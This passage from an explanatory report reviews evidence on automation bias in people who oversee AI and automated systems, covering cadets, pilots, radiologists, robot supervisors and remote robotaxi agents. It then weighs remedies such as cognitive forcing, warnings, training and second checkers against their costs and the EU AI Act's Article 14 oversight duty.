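| Changed their answer (from the tables) | All rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer (from the text) | Not stated | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed to a wrong answer the AI advised | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 9.0% | 3.9% |
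| The same, estimated by a statistical model | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows should match, but the rates in the paper's tables are about twice those in its text, and the paper doesn't explain why. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

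The fourth row is the best measure of over-reliance because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. The rates in the third row are about half as high because they seem to also include rounds in which the AI was right. The paper bases them on 1,592 rounds for the public, which is about how many rounds 702 people would have had with AI advice, right or wrong.

The last row is harder to accept because it seems to count some agreement as rejection. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that cadets are as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. Even if the cadets had guessed every first answer, they would have disagreed with correct advice only about 129 times, but the paper counts 229 rejections. That count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

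The finding on wrong advice looks sounder, but its cause is unclear. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when far more people had used AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice from a system described as well tested, so some of what the paper calls automation bias may have been sensible.

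The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI, AI background, age and sex. But the practice scores came from five two-choice rounds, which are a coarse measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete. In the same model, AI background did not predict errors, which gives little support to the idea that the cadets' education in AI protected them, rather than their other training or their confidence in their own visual judgment.

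Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds, by the rates in the text) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they had been told, but it could not improve their accuracy, because the researchers had made the "well tested" adviser right no more often than the other.

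### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from a survey of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the full survey to test whether a little knowledge of AI is riskier than none. Its model estimates that people with the least AI background changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

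These rates combine changes to right and wrong answers, so they don't show who made the most mistakes. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also based on few respondents, since about three quarters scored below 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the military staff who would do this job, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. The later West Point results are evidence against that assumption and a reason to be cautious about applying other results from online volunteers to trained operators.

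### Pilots who knew the rule

Simulator trials with airline pilots are closer to real work than a ten-round test of cadets, who are still in training. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

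Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Since they already knew the rule but didn't apply it, more instruction in it would probably have changed little.

These pilots flew with the aid throughout, so the trial cannot show what they would have done without it. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

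In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would reduce errors, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link in a post hoc analysis, and pilots who had been careful may simply have been more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

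They also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that were not there. A pilot who expected other signs of a fire might sincerely report having seen them. This is a problem for accident investigators, who often have to ask operators what they noticed.

Both studies show that professionals over-rely on automation, but neither had novices fly the same scenarios, so they don't show whether professionals over-rely less than other people. The results from licensed crews in the Halden nuclear simulator seem more encouraging, since the crews handled a stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation, but their procedure software never gave them a wrong instruction.

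### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

Radiology offers a better test of experience, because researchers can show the same images to junior and senior doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard BI-RADS scale, which sorts findings by how suspicious they are. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each X-ray. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the doctors reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

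*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Experience | X-rays rated correctly, right suggestion | X-rays rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, without AI | The same scans rated clear, with a false AI finding |
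|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. The false findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of the brain scans, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong about the X-rays more often than right when the AI was wrong. Lower self-confidence may be one reason juniors did worse than seniors. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten.

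The fall from 80% to 20% compares the doctors' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. It is often read as the damage done by wrong advice, but right suggestions also widen the gap by raising accuracy. The same doctors' accuracy without AI could be anywhere between the two figures. The brain-scan experiment avoids this problem because its readers also judged the scans without AI.

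A review, *Augmentation or erosion*, adds that the X-ray figures cannot be applied directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate in the test, 30%, was also high. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 65% of X-rays correctly alone, 80% when the AI's suggestion is right, and 20% when it is wrong, with the last two figures taken from the experiment. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the radiologist's accuracy falls to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62%. With one that is right 90% of the time, it rises to 74%. The radiologist is just as easily misled by wrong suggestions in both cases, but makes fewer mistakes overall with the better AI.

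### Experienced robot supervisors step in later

The closest evidence on remote operators comes from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), in which people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. The participants were 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience and five experienced operators. Each watched the robot through a map and camera feeds on four missions. Once per mission, they could intervene by giving the robot a new point to drive to, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground it covered.

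Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stalled. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover by itself and were better at steering it away from trouble. The robot covered more ground after experienced operators helped than when left alone, while novices' help made no significant difference overall and sometimes made things worse. So novices here typically relied on the robot too little. They were still about as confident as the experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while operators with intermediate experience were the least confident, at 4.2.

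On one mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot was still moving, so it showed none of the obvious signs of trouble that most people were waiting for.

The study is exploratory and had only five experienced operators. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four missions as if four different people had done them, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The experienced operators already knew this kind of robot or this simulator, so their skill might not transfer to another system.

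### A trial in real breast screening

The experiments with wrong advice all took place in test sessions. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) studied Swedish radiologists who used AI in their ordinary work. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray.

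Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were diagnosed within about two years, before the next screening. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% both with and without AI. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it.

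Radiologists could still have over-relied on the AI. If the AI cleared an X-ray with a tumour on it and the radiologist trusted that result, the cancer would usually have been diagnosed later. There were 82 such later diagnoses with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance, so the trial gives no sign that radiologists missed more cancers overall because of the AI. It cannot show how many of the 82 a radiologist would have caught without AI, because the published counts do not separate cancers the AI missed from those it marked and a radiologist dismissed.

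The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the rule for when a second radiologist reviews the images, so the gain can't be attributed to the software or the doctors alone.

In another reader study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of X-rays that contained far more cancers than usual. AI support reduced the share of cancers they found by 7% and cut reading time by 38%. Even without AI, they flagged cancers much more readily and raised more false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays in routine screening. This suggests that people read differently when they expect to find many cancers, so error rates from such tests may not apply to a clinic where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

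### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Most workplaces don't run such trials, and we know about over-reliance there mostly from accidents. Researchers often cite two military cases, usually as opposites.

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

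The Navy's investigation supports a somewhat narrower claim, that the crew's reports contradicted correct data from AEGIS. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. AEGIS supplied the measurements, but the crew decided what they meant. Those who reported a descent may have disbelieved the correct numbers, misread them, or not looked at them again after deciding that the aircraft was hostile. Only disbelieving the numbers would count as rejecting the automation. In any case, relying more on the system's data could have prevented the disaster.

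During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in the software that tracks aircraft and identifies them as friendly or enemy, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little to check the software against, although people often cite the Patriot losses as plain examples of automation bias. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, the jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment for a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. This was over-reliance in the strict sense, because disagreeing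 with the software would have given a better result. It is much less clear that a careful crew with the same screen and as little time would have held fire.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxis are the closest real-world match for the operator at the desk. In January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB reports that the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car drove past the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

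The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) gives the events in a different order, with the passing traffic prompting the car's question. The order matters for understanding the agent's mistake because, in the NTSB's version, the agent may have watched a human driver pass the bus just before answering and could have inferred that the bus was not loading children.

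The software had stopped correctly and moved off only because it accepted a person's wrong answer, so on the facts known so far, this incident is not an example of an operator over-relying on automation. The remote agent may have looked too briefly, seen a blurred or delayed picture, or had a view that hid the signals. A wrong answer from remote staff can override the software's correct decision, even though companies often present those staff as a safeguard.

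Remote staff also can't be blamed for Waymo's school-bus problem as a whole. The Star reports that the company had recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, and a remote agent's answer is known to have contributed to only one later case. Federal regulators were still investigating in November 2026 whether the software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

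When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB places both actions after the collision, so the case doesn't show how well anyone was supervising the car beforehand. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed a crash with US regulators as a "remote operator collision". The label shows that a remote operator was involved in controlling the car, but not whether the operator overlooked something, could not see it, or trusted the wrong part of the display.

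### What can an investigation establish about attention?

Investigators can often reconstruct what the system measured, what it sent to the screen, and which button the operator pressed and when, then compare this with the procedures and training. In the Austin case, they could check whether the stop arms were visible in the video the agent received. If the video arrived late or the arms were out of frame, closer attention by the agent would have made little difference.

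If the arms were visible, the log is less useful. An answer one second after the request opened would suggest the agent had barely looked, but an answer after fifteen seconds could mean the agent had carefully studied the wrong part of the picture or had been reading another request. Control rooms seldom record where operators look, and even an eye tracker would not show what they understood.

Investigators can also ask the operator, but by then the operator knows the outcome, may fear for their job, and may sincerely remember cues that were never there, as the pilots in the simulator did. Preliminary reports usually leave the question open. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

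Accident files also leave out the times an agent answered correctly after an equally brief glance. To estimate how often agents make this mistake, a company would have to check a random sample of ordinary requests against the recorded video.

Investigators could narrow down the cause of a single mistake by showing the same recording, at the same speed and on the same kind of screen, to other trained agents who don't know what happened. If most of them also answered "No", the picture or the question would be the more likely cause. If nearly all answered "Yes", a lapse in the original agent's attention would be the better explanation, though agents who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do during a shift.

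## Which changes to displays and procedures reduce over-reliance?

Either a better display or a change in how remote agents check might have prevented the mistake in Austin. Researchers have tested both kinds of change, mostly in short laboratory sessions with people who had just learned the task.

### Deciding before the advice appears

A robot company could hide the "clear to cross" label until the operator has looked at the feed and chosen "go" or "wait". An operator who had already noticed a cyclist would have a reason to doubt the label. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

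The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people an AI that was sometimes wrong. Depending on the design, people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these three forcing steps significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the paper with the maze experiments, reports that the steps also made people follow correct advice less often, so their overall results did not differ significantly from those of people without an AI. The steps seem to have made people more reluctant to agree in general rather than better at spotting mistakes. That reluctance could still be useful at a crossing, where a wrong "go" does far more harm than a needless wait.

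People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction than consumers do. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test people who had a queue of robots waiting for them. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. A company that tried the step on its keenest operators would therefore probably overestimate how much it would help the rest.

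Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the car-pricing experiment described earlier, all participants answered before seeing the AI's estimate but still abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Answering first gives people something to compare with the advice, but they may give up their answer easily if they are unsure of it.

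Another approach is to show only part of the AI's solution and let the person complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, people followed fewer wrong answers with a partial solution than with no explanation, but the complete solution worked better still. A complete path is quick to check, as in the maze, so hiding part of it probably removed evidence as well as adding effort.

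Deciding before seeing the software's advice also means that a remote operator must do the whole job without help. The advice then serves as a second opinion and saves no time. The display could at least alert the operator only when the advice differs from their decision.

### Making people gather evidence

A milder requirement is to make people collect evidence only during training. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had participants gather evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Later, they chose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

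Once participants had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required. They still performed better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that brief experience with good habits can improve later decisions, but the aid itself could account for some of the gain. To isolate the effect of the requirement, researchers would have to compare these participants with people who had used the aid freely from the start.

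The drop in evidence gathering suggests that a company should not rely on training alone to keep operators gathering it. Software could enforce the habit, for example by disabling the "go" button until the operator opens the camera feed. But an operator can open the feed without looking at it, and many probably would after a few hundred clear crossings.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

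Warnings take little effort to add, so even a small benefit would justify them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested them in three experiments with students or people recruited online. Participants classified pictures of imaginary tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had one particular mix of cells, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

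The table shows how often participants misclassified samples with that mix. The figures for the second experiment combine two groups, whose AIs made opposite kinds of mistakes.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
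| 1 | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because the difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance. The group told that the AI was "20% wrong" did better than the uninformed group, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the session with the AI.

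The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Together, the two experiments suggest that the warning cuts the error rate from about 32% to 24%, which is a useful gain for one sentence of text, though most of the errors remain.

Vicente and Matute also conclude that warnings stop people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI is removed. In the third experiment, unwarned participants still differed significantly at that point from people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment adds little to the second, which had a clearer result.

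The warning did not bring errors down to the level of participants without AI, who made about two on average over all 60 samples in the third experiment. Participants with the AI made nearly four, whether or not they had read the warning, even though the task was easy and the sample was on the screen directly below the wrong advice.

### Training and practice with failures

Training can go beyond a warning by explaining how the mistakes happen. In the follow-up to the flight task, Skitka tested this on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's messages against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every message.

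The students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. Students who learned only that they must check followed 3.31, and the researchers found no significant benefit from that instruction or from the "Verify" prompt.

Training reduced commission errors in this experiment, but none of it reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The figures in Skitka's full report show this, and the abstract of the journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same result. Abstracts of the group's later papers disagree about which kind of error training reduces.

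One possible reason is that a wrong message prompts a trained person to check, but a missing message gives them no cue. If so, operators need another cue for omissions, such as a timer that opens a quiet robot's feed every few minutes. The experiment tested people straight after training, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for months.

Experiencing failures in training might affect operators more than being told about them. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who met rare failures of the decision aid during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice, though still less than they should have. Vicente and Matute cite other studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less. They therefore kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten samples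 in their own experiments, so that a bad first impression would not mask the effect of the warning.

Seeing an aid fail in training can make people too reluctant to use it, even when it is good. Trainers could reduce this risk by showing failures in the conditions where they really happen. For example, operators who practise with crossing advice that fails in snow learn when to check more carefully, rather than only learning to trust the advice less, as they would if it failed at random.

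### Accountability and a second person

Holding operators accountable for results may make them check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability had no significant effect in the earlier trial with professional pilots, who may already feel so accountable for a flight that an experimenter can add little. Accountability also can't help an operator who has too little time or a blurred picture, and it could encourage needless refusals if a company punishes operators for a wrong "go" but not for leaving a robot waiting.

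Adding a second person did not noticeably reduce over-reliance in Skitka's experiment. Pairs of students missed about as many of the events that the aid did not announce as students who worked alone, and followed about as many wrong recommendations. The students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

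The two students were not independent, because they shared a screen and an aid. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. The result is therefore good evidence against simply adding a busy colleague, but we can infer little from it about a second checker who sees the evidence alone, answers without knowing the first answer, and has no other task. Using such a checker roughly doubles the staff time needed.

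### Putting the evidence beside the advice

A display can save the operator the effort of looking for evidence. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, a view of the board cut people's acceptance of wrong choices by more than half, one of the largest effects of any remedy. However, they also accepted fewer right choices. In air traffic control, an extra display of altitudes helped people when an aid gave its first wrong instruction.

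Other results show that placing evidence near the advice is not enough to reduce over-reliance. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, and in the experiments on warnings the sample was right below the wrong label. People in both tasks already had the evidence but did not use it. The puzzle participants, however, could not judge the advice without the board, so the display gave them new information.

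This remedy should therefore help a robot company more if its camera feed is small or distant than if its operators already see the crossing clearly. The company could also crop the feed to the part of the street that the advice depends on, although a tight crop may leave out the cyclist.

### Proposals for deliberate friction

Some researchers think a decision aid should sometimes be harder to agree with. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to do this. A reflection machine prompts the operator with questions about a decision, such as what evidence supports it. A defeater is information that counts against the aid's advice, such as a note that the obstacle detector often misses cyclists in low sun.

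Both are proposals, so their effects on operators are still unknown. The second looks more promising for remote work because it gives the operator something specific to check. A question like "Are you sure?" resembles the "Verify" prompt, which had no effect on Skitka's students. Even a good question may become less effective if it appears two hundred times a day.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people what would help them oversee an AI (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). In four workshops, small groups with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak spots or concentrating on borderline cases.

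Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from these discussions and a theory of what makes work satisfying. They have not tested whether operators catch more mistakes with designs that follow these considerations. Still, an operator who finds the work pointless is unlikely to do it carefully for years, and an hour-long experiment cannot detect this.

### What does an extra check cost?

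Every forcing step delays right actions as well as wrong ones. Suppose an operator gets 150 crossing requests an hour, all with the advice "go", and spends 12 seconds on each. Over an eight-hour shift, the advice is wrong for 12 of the 1,200 requests, and the operator follows it in six of those cases. A forcing step adds eight seconds to each request and prevents two of the six errors.

The delay to the robots is much longer than eight seconds, because requests queue up behind one another. If they arrive at random and the time each one takes varies a good deal, the average wait is roughly:

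time from request to answer = handling time ÷ (1 − share of time the operator is busy)

Without the step, each request takes 12 seconds, the operator is busy half the time, and a robot gets its answer after 24 seconds (12 ÷ 0.5). With the step, each request takes 20 seconds, the operator is busy 83% of the time, and the robot gets its answer after 120 seconds.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the company uses the step only in poor visibility, on the assumption that a tenth of requests but half of the wrong advice come in those conditions.

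| Per shift | No extra step | Step on every request | Step in poor visibility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from request to answer | 24 s | 120 s | about 28 s |
| Extra waiting, all robots together | – | 32 hours | about 80 minutes |
| Wrong "go" advice followed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Extra waiting per error prevented | – | 16 hours | about 80 minutes |

Nearly all of the extra waiting is done by robots that could safely have gone. Whether that waiting is justified depends on how much harm a wrong "go" does. If one wrong "go" in a thousand injures somebody, the step on every request adds 16,000 hours of waiting for each injury it prevents, and the targeted step adds about 1,300. A city might well accept either figure, since a robot waiting at the kerb does little harm.

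The calculation probably overstates the benefit of adding the step to every request, because an operator with a growing queue will be tempted to rush the extra check. The errors then return, while some of the delay remains. Adding the step only to risky requests avoids most of this, but the company has to know which requests those are. Weather records, past errors and informative confidence labels could help identify them.

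### The duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act will require providers to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output, which the law calls automation bias.

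The duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in an amending law of July 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their makers significantly change the design, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

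The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sector rules take precedence. Article 14 will therefore probably affect many delivery robots only indirectly, through new machinery requirements that the Commission must write. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems and apply by 2 August 2028.

Making people aware of automation bias seems to be a weak remedy on its own. An overseer can know about the bias and still not suspect it in a particular decision. Skitka's training, which is close to what the law describes, prevented about a third of commission errors but no omission errors. The general warning helped in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments but barely helped in the next. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew that they should have looked for other signs.

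Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the duty as one of giving notice. They argue that the law should instead demand measures that work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the company using the system controls the workload, much of the training and the working environment. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign competent, trained people and support them, but does not mention automation bias. In the robot example, the operator could still have twenty requests waiting even if the provider's warning were perfect.

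The law has one stronger measure, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. Separate verification matters, since Skitka's pairs worked side by side at one screen and did no better than individuals.

Enforcement will be difficult. A single wrong decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and perhaps the time stamps of decisions. They also warn that providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to reject too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover such a duty. Technical standards could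 define what counts as enough, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Before selling a system, a provider could test whether its measure reduces over-reliance. Trained operators would work through cases with and without the measure, including some where the system gives wrong advice and some where it misses an event. The provider would count how often operators follow the wrong advice, overlook the missed events, and reject correct advice. Skitka's training would have passed this test for wrong advice but failed it for missed events.
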